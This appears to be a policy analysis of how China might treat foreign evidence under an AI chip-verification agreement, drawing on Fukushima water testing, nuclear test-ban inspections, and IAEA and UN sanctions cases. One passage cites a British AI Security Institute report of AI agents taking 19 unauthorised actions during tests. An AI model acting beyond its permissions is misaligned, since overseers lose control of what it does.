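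Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who took part in the same talks, proposed red lines for military AI and a hotline for incidents, AsiaOne reported. Jiang also wanted a common definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the two countries could use the same words to justify different practices. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. An agreement on chips would also need to define terms such as "advanced chip plant". Otherwise, even with accurate ASML records, the countries could disagree about whether a plant should have been declared.

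Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that a hotline would work well. She argues that Chinese officials will not communicate with Americans in a crisis until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days or longer. If she is right, China would not answer an ASML file within a 48-hour deadline, and other states might mistake its silence for guilt.

Former officials and experts from China and the United States also discussed semiconductors in Beijing in October 2025, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). They spoke off the record, which would let Chinese participants explore an idea such as supplier reporting without committing their government.

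The most direct work on verifying AI agreements appeared on 24 November 2026. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn broad goals into specific claims that others can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Records of chips and machines would be most useful for the third. The paper calls for research on verification that both sides can trust, and says that practical arrangements will need more research and testing, and discussion with public authorities. Its authors include Chinese scholars, among them Lu Chuanying, who also contributed to the Tsinghua essays. Their participation suggests that Chinese experts can work openly with foreigners on the subject. It is also consistent with the foreign ministry's position, which supports technical research on verification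 but opposes ready-made templates.

Dong Ting, another Tsinghua scholar, gave a small example of how data from an American ally can be acceptable in China. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) opens with a report by Britain's AI Security Institute on 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its tests. Dong cited the report without questioning its source, although the institute is part of the government of one of Washington's closest allies. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the report embarrassed American companies. One article is thin evidence, and Dong gave up nothing by citing the report. But the example fits the theory that reports against interest are more readily believed, and a TSMC record showing undeclared American chips would probably be accepted in the same way.

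## The Fukushima water case: Japanese data under joint testing

In 2023, China rejected data from Japan, an American ally, on radioactive water at the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, even though an international agency had approved the data. A year later, China negotiated the right to take its own samples, and its scientists have tested the water alongside Japanese and other foreign laboratories ever since.

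An earthquake and tsunami in March 2011 severely damaged the plant's reactors. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), treats the contaminated water with the Advanced Liquid Processing System (ALPS). The treatment brings radioactive substances other than tritium below legal limits, according to Nuclear News' *IAEA's Grossi joins seawater sampling at Fukushima Daiichi* (2026). Tritium is very hard to remove because it is a form of hydrogen and becomes part of the water itself. TEPCO therefore dilutes the treated water with seawater before releasing it into the ocean.

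Japan began releasing the water on 24 August 2023 and will continue for decades. China banned all Japanese seafood the same day. China had been the largest foreign buyer, spending about ¥87 billion in 2022. The ban came a month after Japan's chip equipment controls took effect, so Beijing already had another grievance against Tokyo.

### China's objections to the 2023 review

The IAEA reviewed the plan at Japan's request and reported on 4 July 2023 that the planned discharges would have a negligible radiological impact on people and the environment. China's foreign ministry replied that the IAEA had published hastily and that Japan could not treat the report as permission to go ahead. The ministry said the agency had not asked whether releasing the water was justified, tested whether ALPS would keep working in the long term, or confirmed that Japan's data were genuine.

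The ministry was right that the IAEA had not asked whether the release was justified. In its *Second Interlaboratory Comparison on the Determination of Radionuclides in the Marine Environment* (2025), the agency explains that, in line with Japan's request, it reviewed only the safety of carrying out a policy Japan had already adopted. Even if the IAEA was correct about safety, its review did not settle whether Japan should have kept the water in tanks.

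The complaint about data is closer to the problem of chip records. Chinese officials said the IAEA had relied on information from Japan and had compared laboratories' results on only a few samples, all collected by the Japanese side. Laboratories in several countries, including Los Alamos in the United States, had measured water from the tanks, but none was Chinese. A laboratory can measure a sample correctly and still be wrong about the tank if the sample came from somewhere else. TEPCO's history made this suspicion easier to defend, because the company admitted in 2018 that most of the treated water in its tanks still contained radioactive substances other than tritium above the limits for release.

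China had an expert, Liu Senlin, on the IAEA task force that advised on the review. Liu told Global Times in July 2023 that the report was hasty and that the experts had limited influence on it. Having an expert on the task force did not persuade Beijing to trust samples that its own scientists had never handled.

Beijing distrusted the data mainly because Japan had an interest in the result. The data came from the company that wanted to release the water and a government that had approved the release. American influence played little part in Beijing's objections, although Washington supported Japan's plan.

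China still took part in some technical cooperation. In October 2023, two months into the seafood ban, a Chinese government laboratory joined an interlaboratory comparison, in which laboratories measure portions of the same sample and compare results. Six of the ten laboratories were Japanese. Japan's monitoring plan fixed the sampling points, and the samplers used their routine techniques while IAEA staff observed. The IAEA found some discrepancies but no systematic difference between the Japanese results and the others. It did not publish these findings until March 2025, so they cannot have influenced the agreement that China and Japan reached in the meantime.

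### The agreement of September 2024

The two governments announced their agreement on 20 September 2024. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's summary, quoted in Global Times' *Chinese scientists participate in Fukushima water sampling under IAEA's organization* (2025), Japan welcomed long-term international monitoring of the key stages of the discharge. It promised that China and other interested countries could take part "substantively", with independent sampling and comparisons between laboratories. China continued to oppose the discharge itself, but said it would start adjusting its seafood measures based on scientific evidence once this monitoring was under way.

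Japan describes the same arrangement differently. Its ministries say that Japan and the IAEA "concurred" on "additional measures" under the agency's existing framework. *IAEA's Grossi Sees Additional Testing Measures For Fukushima Treated Water Disposal* (Dalton, 2025) links the measures to an agreement between China and Japan. Both descriptions are accurate, so Japan could tell its public that it had widened an IAEA programme, while China could present the measures at home as a concession it had won from Japan.

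The agreement lets scientists sample at three points: treated water in the tanks before dilution, diluted water inside the plant just before release, and seawater and fish after release. The tank samples are the most informative about what TEPCO is discharging, because the ocean dilutes whatever is released. A release that began on 26 October 2026, for example, involved about 7,800 tonnes of treated water containing 1.4 trillion becquerels of tritium (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), according to People's Daily Online's *Japan begins 25th release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater into ocean* (2026). That is about 180,000 becquerels per litre, and TEPCO has to dilute the water to below 1,500 before releasing it.

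### How the scientists split and compared the samples

The IAEA's *"Additional Measures" for Independent Sampling and Analysis* (2025) describes in detail the first joint sampling, which took place by boat on 15 October 2024, about 3 kilometres north-east of the plant. The sampling point was M-103 in Japan's monitoring plan, so Japan had defined the location, although anyone could look it up beforehand.

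The crew filled a 400-litre container with surface seawater, then used the container's valves to fill smaller ones one at a time. Each laboratory received 60 litres for measuring strontium-90 and caesium-137, two radioactive substances that reactors produce, and 2 litres for measuring tritium. Visiting experts could fill their own laboratory's containers, and Japanese contractors filled the rest. The order, valve and destination of every container were recorded so that a laboratory with a strange result could trace its sample. Back on land, staff added acid to the larger containers and checked, boxed and shipped the samples.

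Eight laboratories measured the water. Four were Japanese, and the others were the IAEA's laboratory in Monaco, the Third Institute of Oceanography in Xiamen, the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety and Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory. The Xiamen institute belongs to China's Ministry of Natural Resources, so Beijing got figures from one of its own laboratories. The IAEA selects the foreign laboratories from its network of more than 200, so neither Japan nor China can fill the group with friendly ones.

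Each laboratory sent the IAEA one figure for each substance, with its uncertainty and the lowest level it could detect. The IAEA combined the figures into a reference value, using a weighted average, and gave each laboratory a score:

score = (laboratory's figure − reference value) ÷ uncertainty of that difference

A score between −3 and 3 counts as agreement. If every laboratory estimates its uncertainty correctly, an accurate laboratory's score should fall outside that range only about three times in a thousand.

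### What they found

The table gives the results for October 2024 in thousandths of a becquerel per litre, with each laboratory's score in brackets. Three of the four Japanese laboratories measured each substance.

| Laboratory | Tritium | Strontium-90 | Caesium-137 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 240 (2.6) | 0.84 (−0.4) | 13.8 (3.7) |
| South Korea | 226 (1.1) | 0.56 (−2.9) | 9.7 (−1.9) |
| Switzerland | under 1,300 (no score) | 1.25 (1.5) | 11.1 (0.2) |
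| IAEA | 111 (−1.8) | 1.14 (2.5) | 10.2 (−1.0) |
| Japan (range) | 120 to 150 (−1.4 to −0.2) | 0.80 to 0.91 (−0.6 to 0.1) | 10.3 to 11.0 (−0.9 to 0.1) |
| Reference value | 154 | 0.885 | 10.9 |

Only China's caesium figure failed to agree. It was 2.9 units above the reference value, and the uncertainty of that difference was about 0.8, which gives the score of 3.7. The IAEA called the deviation modest and said it did not cast doubt on the laboratory's competence, but recommended that the laboratory look for the cause. The published report contains no reply from the Chinese scientists.

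All these levels are far below the World Health Organization's guideline for tritium in drinking water, which is 10,000 becquerels per litre, about 65,000 times the reference value. The highest figure, China's own, was 0.24 becquerels per litre.

A sceptic in Beijing could object that the reference value came from the participants, and that Japanese laboratories supplied three of the six or seven scored results for each substance. If those laboratories had all reported falsely low figures, they would have pulled the reference value down and made an honest laboratory look wrong. The caesium results give little support to this suspicion, because the IAEA, South Korean and Swiss figures were all close to the Japanese ones. The tritium results are less clear, because China and South Korea, the two neighbours most worried about the water, reported about one and a half to two times as much as the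 Japanese laboratories, but the IAEA reported less than any of them.

The scoring is also more lenient for laboratories that report large uncertainties. South Korea's tritium figure was 47 per cent above the reference value but scored only 1.1, because its stated uncertainty was more than twice China's. Two laboratories can therefore agree on this test without reporting similar values.

In February 2025 scientists from China, South Korea and Switzerland collected seawater again. Foreign experts also sampled fish and, for the first time, treated water in the plant's tanks. The tank samples went to laboratories in China, France, South Korea and Switzerland, as well as to TEPCO and the IAEA, according to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *The IAEA Published Reports on the Analytical Results of Additional Measures* (2025). On 6 October 2025 the IAEA published the February results,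 along with results for diluted water collected in April. It judged them all consistent with its 2023 conclusion that the effect on people and the environment would be negligible.

A later round, in September 2025, tested the method harder. The boat went to a point only 500 metres from the plant, and laboratories from New Zealand and Russia joined. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported the results in *処理水放出後の海水と魚、6か国とIAEAの分析値がほぼ一致 ロシアの1機関はトリチウムで外れ値* (2026). Moscow State University reported 3.33 becquerels of tritium per litre, about 34 times the reference value of 0.099, and scored 31. The IAEA excluded that figure from the reference value and told the university to fix its procedure before using it again.

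If the Russian laboratory had been the only foreign one, its figure could have started a diplomatic row. But several other laboratories measured the same water, so the mistake was obvious. China's laboratory could establish only that tritium was below 0.2 becquerels per litre, its detection limit. It therefore received no score, but its result still contradicted the Russian figure.

The same round included flounder from a Fukushima fish market. Seven laboratories found between 0.308 and 0.355 becquerels of caesium-137 per kilogram, and all their results agreed with the reference value. China's figure was 0.341, about a three-hundredth of Japan's limit for food. However, a Japanese laboratory had filleted and blended the fish before dividing it, so foreign scientists depended on Japanese staff for part of the process.

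### What China's laboratories announced

China published its first conclusion on 22 January 2025, before the IAEA's report in June. Its National Nuclear Safety Administration said that Chinese institutions had found no abnormal levels of tritium, caesium-137 or strontium-90 in the October samples (Global Times' *Chinese research institutions complete first independent sampling and analysis of seawater* (2025)). It gave no figures and left those to the IAEA. Unnamed experts added that monitoring so far had found no sign of harm to marine life.

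The same experts insisted that Japan's decision to release the water lacked legitimacy and that a single test had limited value. Both positions are compatible with accurate measurements. One clean sample from one place is weak evidence about decades of discharges, and measuring caesium cannot settle whether Japan has the right to discharge the water.

The announcement is strong evidence that the October measurements were sound, because a Chinese regulator was clearing a discharge that its government had condemned for years. But Beijing's interests had probably shifted by then. It had promised in September to relax the seafood ban gradually, and a clean result gave it a reason to do so. Da Zhigang, a scholar at the Heilongjiang Provincial Academy of Social Sciences, told Global Times the following month that joint sampling would help clear the way for imports to resume. The IAEA's published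 figures let outsiders check whether Chinese scientists had simply reported what their government now wanted.

### Accepting the data without acting on them

At the end of June 2025, China's customs administration allowed seafood imports again from 37 of Japan's 47 prefectures. It cited the international monitoring and China's own tests, which had found nothing abnormal. Fukushima, Tokyo and eight other prefectures remained excluded, and exporters elsewhere had to register and supply certificates of origin and radiation tests. The first shipment, scallops from Hokkaido, left in early November.

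The trade lasted about two weeks. Takaichi made her remarks about Taiwan on 7 November, and on 19 November Japanese media reported that China had told Japan it was halting seafood imports again, saying it needed to monitor the water further. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said publicly that Japan had failed to supply technical documents it had promised. She added that Takaichi's remarks had angered the Chinese public so much that Japanese seafood would have no market anyway.

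China did not cite any bad measurements. Judging by the timing and Mao's words, the quarrel over Taiwan explains the halt much better than any change in the water. The joint tests also continued. On 5 December 2025, sixteen days after the reports of the halt, experts from a Chinese laboratory sampled diluted water inside the plant with colleagues from South Korea, Russia and Switzerland, according to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry.

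Chinese laboratories kept taking part in the joint testing in 2026. They sampled seawater and fish in February (Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA continues monitoring of Fukushima waters*). On 24 June their scientists were on a boat off Fukushima with Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA. Five days later China imposed export controls on 40 Japanese companies, accusing them of contributing to Japan's "remilitarization" (ABC News' *China imposes export controls on 40 Japanese entities* (2026)). On 9 July Chinese experts were back inside the plant, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Additional Measures under the IAEA Framework* (2026). Japan also listed China among the participants for sampling in May and October.

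The behaviour of China's laboratories suggests that its trust in the data did not follow its seafood policy, which would imply that Beijing believed the measurements in June 2025 and stopped believing them in November. A government can accept data as accurate without changing a policy because of them. China could similarly accept an ASML delivery record as genuine and still refuse to let inspectors visit the plant.

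China could be taking part without trusting everyone involved. Its scientists gain regular access to a Japanese nuclear site, and Beijing would lose a source of information and some bargaining power if it withdrew them. Because the IAEA runs the programme, China can also keep working with the agency while punishing Japan.

Chinese state media have barely changed their language. In October 2026 People's Daily Online still called the water "nuclear-contaminated" and the discharge unilateral. In August the head of Japan's fisheries federation complained that some countries and regions were still restricting Japanese seafood, according to People's Daily Online's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026). Joint testing has given both governments figures they can use, but it has not ended the dispute.

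It is also unclear how much the testing contributed to the brief reopening of the market. Relations between the two governments were improving in late 2024 and early 2025, and Beijing might have relaxed the ban for that reason alone. The simplest reading is that the tests let China relax the ban without admitting it had been a mistake, but could do so only while China wanted to relax it.

### How far the comparison holds

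Seawater is easier to check than the record of a past shipment, such as a machine ASML sent by air in 2022, because nobody can observe the shipment again. If China doubts a seawater sample, its scientists can collect another, and other countries can sample the open ocean without asking Japan.

The difference is smaller for the water in the tanks. TEPCO had been discharging it for 18 months when Chinese experts first sampled the tanks in February 2025, and China had no way to test the water already in the Pacific. It still accepted an arrangement that covered only future discharges, and did not require proof that every earlier Japanese figure had been right before taking part.

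Joint testing also catches wrong measurements more reliably than it catches selective sampling. Laboratories that test seawater from the same container can catch one another's errors, but they will all miss a problem in water they didn't sample. Japan's monitoring plan fixed the seawater sampling points, and TEPCO knew the visitors were coming. Sampling inside the plant reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because TEPCO still decides which tanks to empty and when.

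Confidentiality was hardly an issue, because the amount of caesium in a litre of seawater is not a trade secret. Japan lost nothing by giving China a share of the sample, but ASML would reveal confidential information if it shared its customer files.

Japan was also the inspected party. It was defending its own conduct and wanted its neighbours to believe its figures, partly so that they would buy its fish, so it had a reason to let Chinese scientists into the plant. China was doing the checking and had no secrets of its own at risk. In the example of the undeclared chip plant, China would be the one accused, based on information from the Dutch. Its willingness to inspect a Japanese nuclear site is therefore weak evidence that it would accept inspections at home because of a Dutch report.

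The case is a better guide to how China might check American compliance, because there too China would be looking for someone else's violations. An international agency's approval and a Chinese adviser on its task force were not enough for China to accept the Fukushima measurements. It accepted them after its own laboratories had received part of the same sample and could compare their results with those of other laboratories.

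## China and foreign intelligence in arms control bodies

Arms control cases are closer precedents than Fukushima for the ASML example, in which China would be the accused. The United States has twice publicly accused China based on its own intelligence or analysis, once over a ship and once over a nuclear test. China has also had to judge foreign intelligence about its friends Iran and North Korea.

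### The search of the Yinhe

In the summer of 1993 the US government said a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed the ship for weeks, and several ports in the region were reluctant to let it dock. The Los Angeles Times (1993) described a compromise in which Saudi Arabia acted as a neutral third party. Chinese and Saudi officials searched the ship in the Saudi port of Dammam, in consultation with American experts.

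The State Department admitted that the search of about 600 containers had "revealed no evidence of these chemicals" and called the inconvenience to China and Saudi Arabia "unfortunate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*.

Saudi Arabia was hardly neutral, since it relied on American forces for its defence. This made its officials more useful to China, because Washington could dismiss a Chinese denial much more easily than a search led by an American partner. China also risked little by accepting the search if it knew what was in the containers.

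Sha Zukang was the chief Chinese representative at the search, according to a press report quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2008). Two years later he became China's chief negotiator for the nuclear test ban.

### What evidence could trigger an inspection

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, negotiated in Geneva from 1994 to 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It provides for an international monitoring network and for inspections at the site of a suspected test. The negotiators disagreed about whether a government requesting an inspection could cite only the network's data or also its own satellite data and other intelligence.

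Johnson, who reported on the talks from Geneva, gives the fullest account of this dispute in *Unfinished Business* (2009). The United States wanted to allow every kind of evidence. It pointed to Iraq, whose advanced nuclear programme had come to light only in 1991, as proof that an international system could not work alone. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude national technical means. China called them "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective", and Sha complained of a country that had appointed itself "world police". China and Pakistan both said they had been victims of false American intelligence. The obvious example for China was the Yinhe.

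China proposed instead that the network have its own internationally funded satellites, and about 60 ground sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. Most delegations thought the satellites too expensive, and some experts doubted that the sensors could distinguish a bomb from lightning. The proposal suggests that China objected less to satellite evidence than to American control of it, although China would also have gained access to images it could not easily collect itself.

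Other countries proposed compromises, some of which would suit supplier data. Russia would have accepted national data of the kind the network collected, such as seismic recordings, but not intercepted communications or reports from spies. France would have let governments use national data but given it a different weight from the network's data. South Africa wanted the treaty's organisation to evaluate national data. Israel suggested that governments could give the organisation direct access to some of their national data. The equivalent for AI would be to let an inspectorate query ASML's database instead of waiting for the Dutch government to send a file.

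The chair of the talks, the Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, settled the matter in his draft of 28 June 1996, which let a government use any relevant information, including national technical means, as long as this was "consistent with generally recognised principles of international law". Negotiators understood the phrase to exclude espionage. Ramaker also stated for the record that verification would be based on objective information and respect states' sovereignty. China was not fully satisfied but accepted this.

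An ASML delivery note would easily pass Ramaker's test, because the company creates it in the normal course of business. A customer list stolen by an intelligence service would fail it. Baazil and Koc allege that ASML once offered to watch its customers for Washington. If its service engineers had been doing this, their reports would be harder to classify.

### Thirty votes out of fifty-one

China did better on how many votes the treaty's 51-state Executive Council would need to approve an inspection. Ramaker had proposed a simple majority, or 26 votes, while China wanted two-thirds, or 34. Sha called the question "make or break" and said China would not sign the treaty otherwise. He then negotiated directly with the United States, and they agreed on 30. Johnson writes that this was the only substantive change to the June draft.

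China feared that the United States and its allies would outvote it on the council. The treaty divides the seats by region, and Europe and North America together have 17. An inspection needs 30 votes, so even if all 17 voted to inspect China, the accuser would need 13 more from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, compared with nine under a simple majority. The higher threshold makes it harder to inspect China based on the claims of a few allied governments, but it doesn't give China a veto.

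The treaty has other protections against abuse. An inspected state may shield equipment and information unrelated to nuclear testing. If the council finds a request "frivolous or abusive", it can make the accuser pay for the inspection or suspend its membership rights. The accuser may send up to three observers, but the inspected state can object to particular people.

China gave way on how soon inspectors should arrive. It had proposed up to three days of compulsory consultation before an inspection, followed by up to three weeks of preparation. The treaty requires inspectors to arrive within a week of the request, because some traces of an explosion fade quickly. Supplier data would seldom be so urgent, because a chip plant would still be there weeks later, though its owners might move the most incriminating machines.

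Zou Yunhua, who took part in the talks for China, later wrote an account of them at Stanford University. Its published summary, CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, says China held firm on two issues towards the end: the abuse of inspections, and the requirement that all states capable of nuclear testing join before the treaty took effect. According to the summary, China signed because it thought the text was the best it could get and "in general balanced". As a Chinese participant, Zou had reason to present China as constructive, but the account agrees with Johnson's on inspections.

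The treaty has never entered into force, so nobody has used these rules against China. China signed it in 1996 but has not ratified it. In *US can untie the nuclear knot*, Sha (2014) blamed American behaviour and predicted that China would ratify if the United States did. The compromise therefore shows which terms China would sign, but not whether it would let inspectors in after a vote went against it.

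### A network whose data every signatory receives

The monitoring network is already operating, although the treaty is not in force. By February 2026, 307 of its 337 planned facilities were certified. They record ground vibrations, sound waves in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which shares the data and its own analysis with all states that have signed the treaty.

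Equal access removes one problem with an ally's report, because no government can choose which recordings the others see. A missing recording is as visible to Beijing as to Washington. But access does little for a government that cannot interpret the recordings. During the talks, the United States wanted the Vienna centre only to process and pass on data. Germany and many developing countries objected that this would leave the judgement to a few technically advanced states. In May 1996 the negotiators agreed that the centre would also screen the data by common criteria, filter it as each state wished and give some technical help. Governments would still decide whether anyone had broken the treaty.

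China has its own national data centre and does not depend on anyone else's summary of the data, but it was slow to contribute data itself. In 2013 none of its stations was connected to the CTBTO in Vienna, and the two sides had spent two years discussing "technical and other issues", according to the CTBTO's *Executive Secretary Lassina Zerbo takes office, travels to China*. In November 2023, when Robert Floyd first visited China as head of the CTBTO, the organisation reported that five of China's 12 planned facilities were certified.

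China's Kunming station, which listens for low-frequency sound, became the country's sixth certified facility in August 2025. In October, Floyd attended a ceremony to begin certifying seismic stations in Xi'an and Shanghai, according to Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that China has been the test-ban treaty's second-largest funder since 2020 and that its radionuclide laboratory takes part in international sample comparisons. A station planned for Beijing still has no site.

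To be certified, a station must send reliable data to Vienna. China is therefore letting equipment on its territory send data abroad, which its internet regulator feared Nvidia's chips might do. The stations are probably more acceptable to Beijing than the chips because Chinese staff run them and they measure the ground and the air rather than the inside of a factory. Copying every ASML record to every member of an AI agreement would be much harder to accept because the records contain trade secrets.

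### The American charge of February 2026

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nor, its test site in the western desert. He said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means exploding the device in a large underground chamber to weaken the vibrations.

Floyd said the same day that the network had recorded nothing "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this finding (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026). But he also said that the network could detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that the reports concerned tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes.

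China used only the first part of Floyd's statement. On 11 February Li Song, its ambassador to the international organisations in Vienna, quoted Floyd's finding and said it "fully demonstrates" that the charge was groundless (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). Li claimed too much, because Floyd would have said much the same thing if China had carried out a test too small for the network to identify.

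Six days later the evidence became less favourable to China. Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said the event had a magnitude of about 2.75. Floyd then confirmed the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The coordinates Floyd (2026) published are about 60 kilometres apart. Both events were far below the 500-tonne level, so it was impossible to say with confidence what caused them.

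*Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) reports that Yeaw gave the Conference on Disarmament more detail on 23 February. He said the Makanchi seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a "probable explosion" that did not look like mining or an earthquake. China denied the charge but did not comment on the seismic events.

Makanchi belongs to the shared network, as ThePrint reported, so the recording did not originate with the United States, although the interpretation was American. China's data centre had received the same recording and could have published its own analysis. China was therefore better placed to answer the accusation than ASML was in the same year, when Washington refused to show the company its evidence. Beijing's silence about the recording is weak evidence against China, because governments rarely discuss their nuclear test sites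 and an innocent China might also have said nothing.

China also questioned the American motive. Li said Washington was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. The suspicion had some basis, because President Trump had ordered nuclear testing on an "equal basis" with other countries in October 2025. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* notes that DiNanno mentioned this order just before discussing the alleged Chinese tests.

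JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) explains that, if the treaty were in force, the United States and China could consult each other, directly or through the CTBTO, and Washington could then request an inspection. An inspection would be less useful now than in 2020, because short-lived gases would have gone, but it might still find an underground cavity or lasting radioactivity. Floyd told the same conference, in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026), that the network was never meant to work alone and that states could take voluntary steps in the meantime.

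The United States has continued working to improve its ability to detect small nuclear blasts. On 30 September 2026 it set off conventional explosives underground for this purpose, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026). Better detection would help Washington reach its own conclusions, but it might not do much to persuade other governments. Yeaw acknowledged that some countries might not fully trust US assessments, and Mukhatzhanova and Alvira expected the Non-Aligned states, a large group of mostly developing countries, to refuse to criticise China on the basis of American claims.

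When China quoted Floyd, it treated the CTBTO as an authority on whether China had broken a test ban. This is weak evidence of trust, because Floyd's first statement suited Beijing. But having quoted him would make it more awkward for Chinese diplomats to call the CTBTO's network an American tool if it later recorded a larger event.

### Iran: from voting yes to voting no

China's view of the IAEA has changed more than once. Sha (2016), in *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang*, recalled that Beijing at first saw the agency as a "watchdog" for the developed countries' interests. After China joined in the 1980s, the agency helped China's nuclear industry meet technical standards, and by 1995 Beijing was "quite favourable" towards it. During the test ban talks, negotiators used IAEA information to decide which 44 countries had to ratify the treaty.

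The IAEA's investigation of Iran relied heavily on national intelligence. In 2005 American officials showed the agency documents, reportedly from an Iranian laptop, that described work on a missile warhead and on explosives. Iran called them forgeries. The IAEA reported in 2008 that it held much of the material only in electronic form and was not authorised to give Iran copies, so Iran had to answer documents it could not examine properly. In November 2011 the agency published a detailed account of the allegations. It said that more than ten member states had supplied information, and it judged the material credible overall when considered alongside its own findings.

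China went along with this for years. It voted in 2006 to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, then supported four rounds of sanctions, and in November 2011 backed an IAEA board resolution expressing "deep and increasing concern". It did so even though the documents came from the United States and Iran's access to them was restricted.

In June 2020 China voted against a board resolution calling on Iran to give inspectors access to two sites, which were suspected partly because of documents Israel had taken from an Iranian archive. Since the earlier vote, the United States had abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, and its relations with China had become much worse. The evidence still came from hostile intelligence services and passed through the same agency, so China's vote probably changed more because of politics than because of the quality of the evidence.

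The attacks on Iran gave China a new argument against IAEA resolutions on the country, that they make the conflict worse. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations, with China voting against. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities on 21 June. Two days later, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song at the Emergency Meeting* (Li, 2025) condemned the American attack but said that China supported the IAEA in doing its work impartially. In November, after Britain, France and Germany had brought back UN sanctions and sought another resolution, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song under the agenda item 6(f)* (Li, 2025) warned that such resolutions "add fuel to the fire".

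After a second round of strikes in 2026, Li directly linked the board's decisions to the bombing. In *H.E. Ambassador Li Song's Statement under the agenda item 5(f) on Iran*, Li (2026) said that Israel and the United States had attacked "precisely after" the June 2025 resolution. Li announced that China would vote against the new draft and said that sending the matter to the Security Council "offers no way out", although China had voted to send it there in 2006.

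The attacks must have taken much longer than a day to plan, so the order of events does not prove that the resolution caused them. But in these three speeches Li objected to what other governments might do once the board had made a finding, and did not dispute any measurement or document. That objection would apply even to accurate evidence.

China, Russia and Iran criticised the agency itself more harshly in a joint statement on 10 June 2026. In the text published by Iran Watch, *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation* (2026), they called some of the IAEA director general's reporting "politically driven". They argued that the reports no longer had a legal basis because the Security Council resolution behind them had expired in October 2025. Beijing could make the same complaint about an AI inspectorate that used ASML's files for a purpose the treaty did not mention.

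China would have another reason to worry about a file on one of its chip plants, because an attacker could use the address given to inspectors to target the plant. An attack on a nuclear-armed state is much less likely than an attack on Iran was, but sanctions are a more realistic fear. An agreement could reduce that fear by requiring a visit or a request for clarification as the first response to a suspicious file, and a separate decision before any penalty.

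### North Korea: the experts and their replacement

The Security Council set up a panel of experts in 2009 to report on how countries were applying its sanctions against North Korea. The eight experts included one from each of the council's five permanent members, one from Japan and one from South Korea. They relied partly on governments' intelligence, such as photographs of ships transferring oil at sea, and asked the countries concerned for a reply.

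Beijing resisted findings it disliked even though a Chinese expert sat on the panel. In 2011 China blocked publication of a report that said North Korea and Iran had traded missile technology through a third country, which diplomats identified as China.

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, and the panel closed at the end of April. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. China's abstention is hard to interpret because Russia's veto was enough to end the panel, so China could let it end without taking the blame.

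In October 2024 eleven countries set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The members include the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, but not China. Chinese officials still say that sanctions and pressure will not solve the problem.

The replacement team consists entirely of the United States and its allies or close partners. It can publish faster than the old panel because neither China nor Russia can block it, but its findings have less authority with outsiders, for the reason Thompson gives about the Security Council.

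### Japanese weapons in Chinese soil

China has cooperated with Japan for decades on the chemical weapons that Japanese troops left behind in 1945, though it often complains about the pace. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which both countries joined in the 1990s, requires a state that abandoned such weapons on another's territory to pay for destroying them. Under a 1999 agreement, Japan supplies the money, experts and equipment, while China provides access and helps with the work. Teams from both countries dig up and identify the shells, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verify the destruction.

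Work began with a mobile plant in Nanjing in 2010. Operations at the largest burial site, Haerbaling in north-eastern China, followed in 2014.

In the 1990s Japan estimated that there were about 700,000 weapons, while China put the number at up to two million. The two governments could start work before agreeing on a figure, because each excavation replaced part of the estimate with shells that both sides could count. If there were a dispute over machine numbers, an AI inspectorate could likewise visit the plants both sides accept as declared before the dispute over the rest is settled.

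In this case, China let foreign specialists work on its territory, including some from a government it deeply distrusts. But the weapons are Japanese and very old, so digging them up reveals little about China's own forces. The obligations also fall on Japan, which pays to clean up contaminated land in China.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Source of the evidence | China's role | What China did |
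|---|---|---|---|
| The Yinhe, 1993 | US intelligence, then a joint search | Accused | Accepted a search with Saudi officials |
| Test ban treaty, 1996 | Shared network and lawful national data | Could be accused | Signed but has not ratified |
| Alleged test, 2026 | US reading of shared seismic data | Accused | Denied the charge and quoted the CTBTO |
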